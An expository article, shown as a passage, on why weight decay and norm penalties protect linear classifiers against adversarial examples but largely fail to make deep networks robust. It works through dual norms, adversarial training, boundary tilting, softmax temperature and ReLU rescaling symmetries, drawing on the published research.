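# Why weight decay does not make deep networks robust to adversarial examples

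## Norm penalties and adversarial robustness in linear models

Weight decay, one of the most common techniques in neural network training, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. This keeps the weights small and often improves accuracy on new data. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that a classifier gets them wrong, such as a photograph of a whale that a network labels a turtle after a change too small for a viewer to notice. For linear classifiers, it is nearly a theorem that weight decay makes a model harder to fool, because a model with small weights responds weakly to small changes in its input. Weight decay mostly fails to protect deep networks, and at levels that leave accuracy usable, an attacker can still fool them with tiny changes.

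Researchers disagree about why weight decay does not make deep networks robust to adversarial examples, and some dispute the premise because weight decay does modestly protect certain networks. Others argue that the size of the weights does not determine what a network computes, that depth weakens the link between weight size and sensitivity, or that the smallest-norm network fitting the data can itself be vulnerable. All of these positions compare deep networks with linear models, where the effect of a norm penalty on robustness can be calculated exactly. That effect is slightly smaller than the usual summary suggests.

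### Attacks, margins and penalties

A two-class classifier computes a score f(x) from an input x and predicts the class from the sign of the score. The true label y is +1 or −1. An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to the input that an attacker picks to make the model err, with size at most ε in some chosen norm. A norm measures the size of a list of numbers. The L2 norm is Euclidean length. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, so an L∞ radius of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel of an image by up to 0.1. The L1 norm is the sum of absolute values, and this section uses it to measure weights.

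*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses a slightly different definition, the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and presents an algorithm to estimate it. For GoogLeNet, an image classifier of that period, the perturbations the algorithm found on ImageNet photographs averaged 0.19% of the length of the image vector.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It moves every input coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises the training loss L:

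x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats this with a smaller step and, after each step, projects the result back into the allowed region around x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard multi-step attack and built a training method around it. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. Adversarial training minimizes the average worst-case loss:

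minimize over the weights: the average over examples of max L(x + δ, y), with the maximum over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In practice, adversarial training runs PGD on each training example and then updates the weights on the perturbed copy. The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, reached 46% robust accuracy against their strongest PGD attack.

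The word "margin" has several meanings in this literature. The *output margin* is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class; with two classes it is y·f(x), which is positive when the model is right. The *input-space margin* is the distance from x to the nearest point that the model classifies differently, so an attacker must move x at least this far. The *parameter-space margin* is the smallest output margin on the training set once the weights are rescaled to unit norm. The Lipschitz constant K is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. If the output margin is m, no perturbation smaller than m/K can flip the prediction.

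A parameter-norm penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with the size of the weights. With the L2 version, training minimizes L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖₂², and one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η gives

w ← w − η(∇L + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L

The factor (1 − ηλ) shrinks every weight by the same small fraction before the usual update, which is weight decay. An L2 penalty is therefore equivalent to weight decay under plain gradient descent, but not under optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each coordinate of the gradient. An L1 penalty instead reduces the magnitude of every weight by a fixed amount, so it tends to push small weights to zero.

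### What the worst perturbation costs a linear model

Now let the score be linear, f(x) = w·x. A constant bias term would change nothing, since the attacker cannot touch it. Adding a perturbation to the input gives

y w·(x + δ) = y w·x + y w·δ

The first term on the right is the original margin. The attacker controls only the second, and wants it as negative as possible. How negative can it get? The answer involves the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, which is the largest value that w·u takes over all vectors u of norm at most 1. Scale u up to length ε, and the worst case is exactly −ε‖w‖\*. Therefore

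min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y w·(x + δ) = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖\*

The dual of the Lₚ norm is the L_q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. L2 is its own dual, and L∞ and L1 are duals of each other. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) explain in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* that the proof for any such pair uses Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, and the fact that some δ always attains equality. Under an L2 limit, the attacker moves the input a distance ε in the direction opposite the weight vector. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker shifts each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. This is the fast gradient sign method, which is exact for a linear model but only an approximation for a network.

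Any reasonable classification loss falls as the margin rises, so the worst-case loss is just the ordinary loss at the reduced margin. Regression works in the same way. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that for squared loss the worst case on one example is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖\*)²

The attacker pushes the prediction further in the direction of its existing error, which adds ε‖w‖\* to the absolute residual. The hard inner problem of adversarial training therefore reduces to computing a norm of the weights.

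Consider a linear classifier with weights w = (3, 4), input x = (1, 0.5), label y = 1 and perturbation size ε = 0.1. The output margin is 3 + 2 = 5. The L2 norm of w is 5 and the L1 norm is 7, so the worst L2 perturbation, (−0.06, −0.08), reduces the margin by 0.5, and the worst L∞ perturbation, (−0.1, −0.1), reduces it by 0.7. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the distance to the decision boundary as the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, which is 5/5 for L2 and 5/7 for L∞.

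| | w = (3, 4) | 10w = (30, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Output margin | 5 | 50 |
| Margin after the worst L2 attack, ε = 0.1 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Margin after the worst L∞ attack, ε = 0.1 | 4.3 | 43 |
| L2 distance to the boundary | 1 | 1 |
| L∞ distance to the boundary | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The right-hand column shows that multiplying w by 10 leaves both distances unchanged. The score becomes ten times as sensitive, so the attack reduces the margin by ten times as much, but the margin is also ten times larger. The same perturbations still fool the classifier, and shrinking w uniformly would not change that either.

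A norm penalty helps make a linear model robust because the training loss constrains the model's outputs. If every training example must have an output margin of at least 1, each lies at least 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, so a smaller norm that still meets this requirement guarantees a larger distance. This is the principle behind the support vector machine, a classifier that finds the separating boundary with the largest distance to the data. In linear models, the smallest L2 distance from a training example to the boundary is also the parameter-space margin, so increasing one increases the other.

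The penalized norm must also match the attack. L2 weight decay controls sensitivity to L2 attacks, but sensitivity to L∞ attacks depends on ‖w‖₁, which can be larger than ‖w‖₂ by a factor of up to the square root of the number of inputs, or 28 for a 28-by-28-pixel image. Goodfellow and colleagues emphasized this growth with dimension. If n weights have average magnitude m, an L∞ perturbation of size ε can shift the score by εmn, so many invisible changes add up to a large one. Their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1.

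### Adversarial training is not weight decay

The identity puts a norm of the weights into the training objective, and so people often say that adversarial training of a linear model "is" weight decay. It is close, but the norm sits in a different place. For logistic regression under L∞ attack, compare

adversarial training: log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁))

L1 penalty: log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) + λ‖w‖₁

In a linear model, adversarial training puts the weight norm inside the loss, where it reduces the margin, while weight decay adds the norm to the loss as a separate term. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the penalty in adversarial training can fade away once the model makes confident enough predictions, because the loss is flat there. The weight decay penalty remains however confident the predictions are.

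In the worked example, the clean logistic loss at a margin of 5 is 0.0067, and the worst L∞ attack raises it to 0.0135, an increase of about 0.007. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 adds 0.7, a hundred times as much. Multiplying w by 10 lowers the worst-case loss to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ but raises the L1 penalty to 7. Adversarial training on this example alone would therefore increase the weights, whereas an L1 penalty would keep them small.

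As the weights grow, the penalty inside the loss fades only for examples farther than ε from the boundary. For a closer example, ε‖w‖\* is larger than the margin, so the exponent is positive and scaling up the weights increases the loss. Adversarial training therefore penalizes a boundary that passes too close to the data, but it may place no lasting limit on the length of the weight vector.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study gradient descent with any constant step size on L∞-adversarial logistic regression. They assume that some linear classifier gets every training example right under every allowed perturbation. They prove that the weights grow without bound, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps, and that their direction slowly converges to the one with the largest worst-case margin at unit L2 norm. Gradient descent on the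 ordinary loss converges to a different direction, the one with the largest clean margin.

Feng and Paudice use a two-point dataset to show that their convergence rate is tight, and it also illustrates how the minimum-L2-norm direction differs from the robust one. The points x₁ = (0.5, 0.25) and x₂ = (0.5, 0.5) both have label +1, and the attacker has an L∞ budget of ε = 0.25. The smallest-L2-norm weight vector that gives both points an output margin of at least 1 is (1.6, 0.8), which has length 1.79. But the attacker can reduce the second coordinate of x₁ to zero, so the robust direction is (1, 0), which ignores that coordinate. Scaled to the same output margin, it becomes (2, 0), which is longer. The smallest L∞ distance from a data point to the boundary is 0.5 for this vector and 0.42 for the shorter one, while the smallest L2 distances are 0.5 and 0.56. Even with two inputs and two examples,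 minimizing the L2 norm is the wrong objective if the attacker has an L∞ budget.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that L1 weight decay is "more worst case" than adversarial training, because its penalty remains even when the model classifies examples confidently enough to withstand the attack. With more than two classes, it overestimates the damage even more, because it penalizes the weights as though the attacker could perturb each class's score separately, when usually no single perturbation aligns with every class's weight vector. They argued that the overestimate grows again with hidden layers, and used this to explain a poor result with L1 decay on a deep network.

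Is there an attacker for whom a penalty outside the loss is exactly right? There is, and Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, identified it before adversarial examples became a subject. Their attacker has one budget c to share across the whole training set. They use the hinge loss, max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0), and data that no linear classifier can separate. Every choice of weights then gets at least one example wrong, and on that example the hinge loss rises one for one with lost margin. The attacker can do no better than spend everything there, which adds exactly c times a norm of w. So the worst case equals

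c‖w‖ + the sum of the hinge losses

with the attacker's budget measured in the dual norm. This is the standard norm-penalized support vector machine. Xu and colleagues regarded the shared budget as an advantage, because giving each of m examples its own budget c allows a total disturbance of mc, which they thought too conservative for ordinary noise. For security the judgement goes the other way. An attacker at test time faces no quota, and every input can move by the full ε.

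*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) places both kinds of attacker in a single family for squared loss. At one end, every example has the same fixed budget, which gives adversarial training, with the norm inside each squared term. At the other, the attacker can move budget between examples as long as its root mean square stays within ε. The objective then becomes the square of (root-mean-square error + ε‖w‖\*), so the norm is added to the error of the whole training set. With an L∞ attacker, this objective has the same solution as the square-root lasso, an established method for sparse regression. On this account, whether a norm penalty and adversarial training agree depends largely on how the attacker may divide the budget.

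For squared loss with fixed budgets one can see the remaining difference by multiplying out. Writing r for the residual,

(|r| + ε‖w‖\*)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖\* + ε²‖w‖\*²

Under an L2 attack, the last term is the penalty λ‖w‖₂² that ridge regression adds to least squares, with λ = ε². The middle term has no counterpart in ridge regression. It multiplies the norm by the size of the current error, so it penalizes the weights strongly while the model fits badly and less as the fit improves.

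Sabelli (2026) makes this precise in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* for stochastic gradient descent on high-dimensional Gaussian data. Up to constant factors, the risk evolves as it would in ordinary least squares with a learning rate and an L2 penalty that both change during training. When training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression whose penalty is the value the changing penalty settled on. A fixed weight decay could therefore reach the same solution, but only with a coefficient that depends on the data and on how training went.

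### Exact fits and the smallest norm

The difference between a norm penalty inside the loss and one added outside it is clearest when a model has more parameters than training examples. Many weight vectors then fit the training data perfectly, and these are called interpolators. Researchers often use the interpolator with the smallest norm as a simplified model of large neural networks, which also fit their training data and still generalize.

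Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues prove that, when the training inputs are linearly independent, the interpolator with the smallest dual norm minimizes the adversarial squared loss if and only if the perturbation radius ε is at or below a threshold computable from the training data. Every positive radius up to that threshold therefore gives the same solution. In contrast, ridge regression approaches the minimum-L2-norm interpolator only as its penalty goes to zero, and the lasso approaches the minimum-L1-norm interpolator in the same way.

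A single training example shows why. Let x have length 1 and let y = 1. The best w is some multiple a of x, and the square root of the adversarial loss is |1 − a| + ε|a|. Between a = 0 and a = 1, this is linear with slope ε − 1. If ε is below 1, it decreases, so the best choice is a = 1, an exact fit. If ε is above 1, it increases, so the best choice is a = 0, a model that ignores its input. Ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which decreases smoothly from 1 towards 0 as λ grows but equals neither for any positive, finite λ. With ε = 0.5, adversarial training fits the example exactly, while ridge regression with the matching λ = 0.25 gives a = 0.8.

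Squared error has zero slope at a perfect fit, so adding even a very small separate penalty moves the solution away from it. The cross term gives the adversarial loss a kink at that point. A small residual therefore raises the loss at a rate proportional to ε‖w‖\*, and the perfect fit remains optimal until ε is large.

In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues found that the training error of adversarial regression dropped abruptly to zero at the threshold, while the errors of ridge regression and the lasso approached zero gradually. The methods behave much more alike when data are plentiful. On a medical dataset with 442 patients and 10 variables, L∞-adversarial training and the lasso produced almost indistinguishable coefficients as the strength of each was varied. Stefansson and colleagues have since extended the interpolation result to their whole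 family of attackers, with a higher threshold when the attacker can reallocate its budget most freely.

The strongest case for small norms in the linear theory is that, among all models that fit the data exactly, the smallest-norm one is optimal against every attack up to a certain radius, without any adversarial training. In simulated Gaussian data, this radius rose with the ratio of features to examples, so larger models did better. But the norm being minimized has to match the attack. For the minimum-L2-norm interpolator under L∞ attack, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues prove a bound on the extra error that grows with the square root of the number of features, and in that setting adding features can make a model more fragile.

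### What the linear argument relies on

This analysis depends on the structure of a linear model. The model has a single weight vector, so there is only one norm to shrink, and different weight vectors always compute different score functions. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is w at every point, so the model is equally sensitive at the training examples and everywhere else, and one signed gradient step finds the exact worst-case L∞ perturbation.

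For nonlinear functions, the search for the worst input is non-concave and generally intractable, as Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) note in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*. They recover the closed form for kernel methods, which are linear models on a fixed and possibly infinite set of features, but only by letting the attacker perturb the features instead of the input.

A penalty on weights looks like a defence because, in a linear model, the dual norm ‖w‖\* is the Lipschitz constant, so penalising that norm directly reduces the sensitivity that the attacker exploits. A deep network has many weight matrices with nonlinear units between them. Weight decay shrinks the sum of the matrices' squared entries, which is a different quantity from the network's sensitivity.

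## The case that weight decay gives some robustness

In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) defend weight decay, though they accept that uniformly shrinking a linear classifier's weights does not move its boundary. They argue that the size of the weights during training determines which examples influence the boundary. A model trained with small weights therefore ends up with a different boundary, often one farther from the data. Tanay and Griffin (2018) develop this argument in more detail in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*.

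### Weight decay rescales the loss

The score of a linear classifier is a distance multiplied by a norm. If d(x) is the signed Euclidean distance from x to the boundary, then w·x + b = ‖w‖₂ d(x), and the logistic loss on one example is

log(1 + exp(−‖w‖₂ · y d(x)))

The direction of w and the bias b/‖w‖₂ determine each example's distance from the boundary. The length of w only stretches or compresses the loss curve, but this changes how much each example influences training. An example's influence on the next update is proportional to the slope of the loss at its score, which is 1/(1 + exp(‖w‖₂ · y d(x))). For two examples at distance 1 from the boundary, one correctly classified and one misclassified, the misclassified example has about 22,000 times the influence of the other when ‖w‖₂ = 10. When ‖w‖₂ = 0.1, it has only 1.1 times the influence, so the correctly classified example still affects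 the boundary almost as much.

Tanay and Griffin work out both extremes. As the norm grows, the loss approaches ‖w‖₂ · max(−y d(x), 0), which is zero for every correctly classified example, so training only reduces the distance by which the model gets examples wrong. As the norm shrinks, the loss approaches the straight line log 2 − ½‖w‖₂ · y d(x), and training maximizes the average of y d(x) over the whole training set. They call this average the adversarial distance. For two classes of equal size it equals

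½ ‖j − i‖₂ cos θ

where i and j are the mean inputs of the two classes and θ is the angle between w and the line that joins them. The average is largest at θ = 0, the direction of the nearest-centroid classifier, a simple model that assigns each input to the class with the closer mean. A stronger weight penalty therefore moves the boundary away from fitting the hardest examples and towards separating the two class averages.

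This is an average distance, not robust accuracy, and it does not depend on the bias. At the strongest penalties in Tanay and Griffin's experiments, the weight vectors of support vector machines pointed in the nearest-centroid direction, but the classifiers had very high error rates because the bias was badly off.

In the same terms, the loss for adversarial training against an L2 attacker is

log(1 + exp(−‖w‖₂ · (y d(x) − ε)))

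Galloway and colleagues consider weight decay, which scales the loss curve, safer than adversarial training, which shifts the data along it. If ε is large enough, adversarial training puts every example on the wrong side of the boundary and becomes unstable, whereas a very heavy weight penalty makes the model underfit but does not destabilize training. This is a fair description of the extremes, but a weaker reason to prefer weight decay in general, because no classifier could withstand an attacker whose ε is large enough to turn one class into the other.

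### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, explain why a boundary that separates the data well can pass close to it. Images vary a lot in some directions of input space and hardly at all in others. If the boundary tilts along a direction in which the data barely vary, almost no predictions change, but the boundary comes closer to every example.

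They derive the size of the effect for Gaussian data. Suppose the variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the second direction changes only 0.2% of the predictions, but if that direction is perpendicular to the line between the class means, the tilt also reduces the average distance to the boundary by a factor of about six.

They argue that overfitting causes the tilt, because low-variance directions let a model fit a few noisy examples that it could not otherwise separate. They tested this on artificial images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black for one class and white for the other. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. A support vector machine with a suitable norm penalty ended up 3° from the nearest-centroid direction, and its adversarial examples were very weak. Without the penalty, the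 machine fitted every noisy image, its weight vector turned by 87°, and barely perceptible changes fooled it. On handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST, a standard set of digit images, the angle rose from 4° at the strongest penalty to 83° at one of the weakest. Test error was lowest at a penalty between these two.

The ridge regression formula shows why weight decay works against tilting. Ridge multiplies the least-squares weight along a principal direction of the data with variance v by v/(v + λ). With λ = 0.01, a direction with variance 1 keeps 99% of its weight, while a direction with variance 0.0001 keeps 1%.

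Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, also blame low-variance directions, but for the opposite reason. In their example, wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from insects, but the smallest birds overlap with the largest insects, and only a low-variance feature, the presence of a beak, tells those apart. Gradient descent has to use a step size small enough for the high-variance direction, so it learns very slowly along the low-variance one. Training then stops with a boundary that separates the data but lies close to it. They prove this slow convergence for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, and report large robustness gains from longer training and from second-order optimizers, which correct for differences in curvature.

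If they are right, the boundary relies too little on low-variance features, and strong weight decay would reduce robustness further. Which account applies seems to depend on whether the low-variance directions carry noise or real information about the class. Natural images probably contain both.

### Directions the data never use

The case for decay is cleanest where the data do not vary at all. In a linear model, the gradient of the loss on an example is a multiple of the input x. If every training input is perpendicular to some direction, the component of w in that direction, w⊥, receives no gradient and keeps whatever value it had at initialization. With an L2 penalty, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies it by (1 − ηλ), so after T steps

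w⊥(T) = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ w⊥(0)

where the exponent T is the number of steps.

Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) give the same scores on both inputs, but the inputs lie at distance 1 from the first vector's decision boundary and 0.2 from the second's. Both vectors give the same loss, so only weight decay removes the 5, and it may do so slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 61% of the second component remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000.

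*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) extends this to a nonlinear network. The network has d inputs and m hidden units, and computes N(x) = Σ uᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x), where ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The data lie in a linear subspace that leaves ℓ of the d dimensions unused. Gradient descent trains only the first-layer weights wᵢ, which start as random Gaussian values with variance 1/d. The output weights uᵢ stay fixed at ±1/√m.

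Their first theorem concerns training without a penalty. At any input in the subspace that activates k hidden units, the part of the network's gradient perpendicular to the subspace has length at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the units are active and half the dimensions are unused, that is about 0.35, however many inputs the network has. A typical input has length around √d, and the output on the hardest training examples grows only as a power of log d, so the perturbation that this gradient suggests is small relative to the input.

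A large gradient does not prove that an adversarial example exists, so a second theorem constructs one. Moving any input in the subspace along a single direction, perpendicular to all the data, flips its prediction, and the distance required is proportional to the network's output at that input. The proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which Melamed and colleagues describe as a technical limitation. The limitation is severe, since for MNIST's 784 inputs it allows at most three hidden units. The gradient theorem has no such restriction.

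The third theorem adds an L2 penalty and bounds the perpendicular gradient from above by

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ √(2kℓ / md)

Once the first factor falls below 1/√(2d), the gradient is so small that an attacker who leaves the data subspace would need a perturbation roughly as long as the input. With 784-dimensional inputs and the learning rate and penalty above, the factor takes about 74,000 training steps to fall that far. Melamed and colleagues also trained small networks on seven points along a line in the plane. Without a penalty, the decision boundary passed close to the points, but with one it crossed the line at a steep angle and stayed far from them, in both a two-layer and a five-layer network.

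This mechanism also works in deep networks. If the first layer is fully connected, the gradient for its weights is always a product of some vector and the input x, whatever layers follow, so the weights in unused directions still change only through decay.

The protection covers only directions outside the data subspace, though. Starting from smaller random weights has the same effect on the unused component of the weights as decay. Melamed and colleagues tried this on a three-layer network trained on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. Perturbations outside the subspace had to be larger to succeed, but those inside it worked almost as well as before. Real images also lie only approximately in a subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions hold 95% of the variance. The remaining 5% is enough for the loss to produce a gradient in the other dimensions and for a network to overfit.

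### Handwritten 3s and 7s

Galloway and colleagues' main experimental evidence for linear models comes from revisiting Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression on 3s and 7s, with the same fast gradient sign attack at ε = 0.25. Galloway and colleagues set the initial weights to the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, then trained for 10,000 steps with an L2 penalty of λ = 0.05. Compared with the original model, error under attack fell from 99% to 59%, and clean error rose from 1.6% to 4%.

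| Model | Clean error | Error under attack, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues' model | 1.6% | 99% |
| Difference of class means | about 5.2% | about 60% |
| The same start, then training with L2, λ = 0.05 | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, L2, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| Random start, L1, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

The second row shows that nearly all of the improvement came from the starting point. The mild penalty mostly kept the weights near the class means while training recovered some clean accuracy. The two models with a random start are better evidence for decay itself, but they needed a penalty 65 times as strong. L1 decay did better than L2, as expected from the dual-norm argument for an L∞ attack, and with λ = 32 it reduced the error under attack to 25%. Even so, an error of 59% is worse than guessing. Galloway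 and colleagues reply that some of the perturbed digits are ambiguous to people too, since the attack at this ε visibly blends in the average digit of the other class.

Adversarial training did much better by this measure, at about the same clean accuracy, but Galloway and colleagues reject the result as degenerate. Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that the penalty inside the loss could fade, but at ε = 0.25 it did not. Most examples stayed in the part of the loss where the penalty is active, the weights shrank, and training ended by making aggressive changes to a few remaining weights. At ε = 0.5, training failed altogether. Galloway and colleagues then built an attack that sets a small number of pixels to their maximum value, at the positions where the adversarially trained weights were most extreme. This attack reduced that model to chance, while the L2 model was reasonably robust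 to both attacks.

The few-pixel attack shows that robustness to one kind of perturbation may not extend to another. It is a lopsided comparison between defences, though, because Galloway and colleagues chose the pixels by looking at one model's weights and then tested the other models on the same pixels. They also say that the attack works on a model with heavy L1 decay, so the weakness is not unique to adversarial training.

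Galloway and colleagues object more broadly that adversarial training pushes a model to fit low-variance directions, because it shifts the classes together and makes them harder to separate. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures the opposite for deep networks, that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along those directions. Galloway and colleagues concede that adversarial training with medium or large ε seems to work well for deep networks, and they attribute this to the networks' capacity to fit noise as well as signal.

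### Weight decay as a softmax temperature

To extend the scaling argument to deep networks, Galloway and colleagues consider a ReLU network with l layers and no biases or normalization layers. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive factor c multiplies its output by c. If every weight in the network shrinks by a factor c, the factors from the l layers multiply, so the final scores, or logits, shrink by cˡ.

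The softmax function turns logits z into class probabilities, and a temperature τ controls how sharp they are:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Multiplying all the weights by c < 1 is therefore the same as raising the temperature to 1/cˡ. With c = 0.9, the temperature is about 1.5 in a four-layer network and about 8 in a 20-layer one. Higher temperatures give softer probabilities, so correctly classified images still contribute to the loss, as they do in the linear case when ‖w‖₂ is small.

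For networks with biases, Tanay and Griffin write a two-class score as s(x) = ‖∇ₓs(x)‖₂ d(x), where d(x) is a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. The gradient norm replaces ‖w‖₂ and varies with the input. They argue that weight decay can control the gradient norms at all inputs together, and that heavy decay is therefore a simple form of adversarial training. Both groups also report some benefit in small convolutional networks.

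If a softer loss were enough for robustness, training at a high temperature should make a deep network robust without weight decay. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 at several temperatures and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at an L∞ radius of 8/255. At a temperature of τ = 1, the network classified no test images correctly under attack. At τ = 100, its accuracy was 95% on clean images and 94% under attack.

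That result overstates the protection, which Xuan and colleagues say does not hold against targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen wrong class. They explain that the untargeted attack has little gradient to follow and no clear wrong class to move towards. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different objective, accuracy was 37% at τ = 100, compared with 19% at τ = 1. The higher accuracy is probably due more to the attack failing to find adversarial examples than to the decision boundary being far from the inputs. Training at high temperature rewards large raw logits, and Xuan and colleagues ran the attack at τ = 1, where large logits saturate the softmax and leave almost no gradient.

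Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, show this kind of failure in text classifiers. They changed only a trained model's temperature at test time, which cannot affect its predictions. Accuracy under one word-substitution attack rose from 18% to 54%, but the gain largely disappeared once the attacker recalibrated the temperature. They also found that raising the temperature during training gave some genuine robustness to unseen attacks, which modestly supports the scaling argument.

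Temperature is an imperfect stand-in for weight decay, because without a penalty the weights can grow to cancel it. In a 50-layer ReLU network without biases, increasing every weight by 10% is enough to cancel a temperature of 100. Weight decay resists that growth, so its effect on the loss can last. But it gives only coarse control over the loss in a deep network, because a small change in the weights can move the loss from one extreme to the other.

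### What carries over to deep networks

Another experiment in Tanay and Griffin's 2016 paper counts against this argument. They again trained support vector machines on 3s and 7s, but first either normalized each pixel or whitened the images, which means rescaling every principal direction to the same variance. With the penalty chosen for best accuracy, test errors were only 1.2% and 1.5%. But in the original pixel space, the weight vectors were at 86° and almost exactly 90° to the nearest-centroid direction. After whitening, a perturbation with a length of around 10⁻¹⁸ could change the prediction.

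In ridge regression, once every direction has the same variance, the penalty shrinks the noisy directions no more than the useful ones. L2 decay therefore keeps the boundary from tilting only when the scale of the features matches the distances an attacker cares about. In a deep network, the weights of every layer after the first multiply learned features instead of pixels, and the variance of those features need not correspond to distance in pixel space. Decay can stop a later layer from relying on a low-variance feature and still leave the boundary close to the images.

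Underfitting is the other difficulty. In Tanay and Griffin's 2018 experiments with pairs of digits, low training error conflicted with large adversarial distance, and the penalty that maximized distance was much stronger than the one that minimized test error. The robust 3-versus-7 model made two and a half times as many mistakes on clean digits as the original. That loss is tolerable for digits because the class means alone classify about 95% of them correctly. Class means are much less informative for photographs of cats and dogs, so a penalty strong enough to push a model towards them would reduce accuracy far more.

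Galloway and colleagues do not think the loss of clean accuracy disqualifies weight decay as a defence, because they consider the usual requirement that a defence must not seriously harm clean accuracy too arbitrary to serve as a constraint. They also found that the more their networks underfit, the more gradually accuracy fell as the attack grew stronger. Tanay and Griffin are more cautious because, in their experience, weight decay helps less as models become more nonlinear. They leave open whether closer attention to the scale of the logits would fix this or whether nonlinearity is a fundamental obstacle.

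## The case that the size of the weights does not fix the function

In a linear model, the function fixes the norm of the weights. In a ReLU network, infinitely many settings of the weights compute the same function, and their norms range from some minimum to arbitrarily large values. Whether an attack succeeds depends only on the function. On this view, weight decay fails to protect deep networks because it shrinks the norm of the weights, which has no fixed relation to the function being attacked.

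### Rescaling symmetries

The symmetry comes from the way a ReLU's output scales with its input, which mathematicians call positive homogeneity. A hidden neuron with input weights w, bias b and output weight v adds v·ReLU(w·x + b) to the score. Multiply w and b by any positive number c, divide v by c, and the contribution is the same for every input:

(v/c) · ReLU(cw·x + cb) = v · ReLU(w·x + b)

With one input and no bias, a neuron has just two weights, and three settings of them show the problem.

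| Input weight | Output weight | Function | Lipschitz constant | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ReLU(x) | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | ReLU(x) | 1 | 100.01 |
| 7 | 7 | 49·ReLU(x) | 49 | 98 |

The first two networks compute the same function, so they are equally vulnerable to adversarial examples, even though the squared norm of the weights is fifty times larger in one than in the other. The third network is 49 times as steep as the second, but its weights have a smaller norm.

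Every hidden neuron has its own free factor c, but the version most common in the literature uses one factor α for a whole layer. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes this version, which multiplies a layer's weight matrix and biases by α and divides the next weight matrix by α. Shrinking every weight in the network together, which the previous section treated as a change of softmax temperature, changes the scores, but rescaling by c or α does not, so every input-space margin also stays the same.

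### Where the argument comes from

The argument came to the study of robustness from two debates on other subjects. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) wanted a better training algorithm. They pointed out that two networks can compute the same function and still change by different amounts after a gradient step with the same learning rate. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by two weights, x = 1, the learning rate is 0.01, and the loss falls by one unit for each unit the output rises. One step takes the weights (1, 1) to (1.01, 1.01), which raises the slope of the function from 1 to about 1.02. One step takes (10, 0.1) to (10.001, 0.2), which raises the slope from 1 to about 2.

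They tested this on networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons each. Starting from an ordinary random initialization, they picked neurons at random, multiplied each one's incoming weights by ten times a random number and divided its outgoing weights by the same amount. This did not change the starting function. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent and AdaGrad, an optimizer that adapts the step size of each weight, still did much worse from the rescaled start. In many cases the error was too high to fit on the plots.

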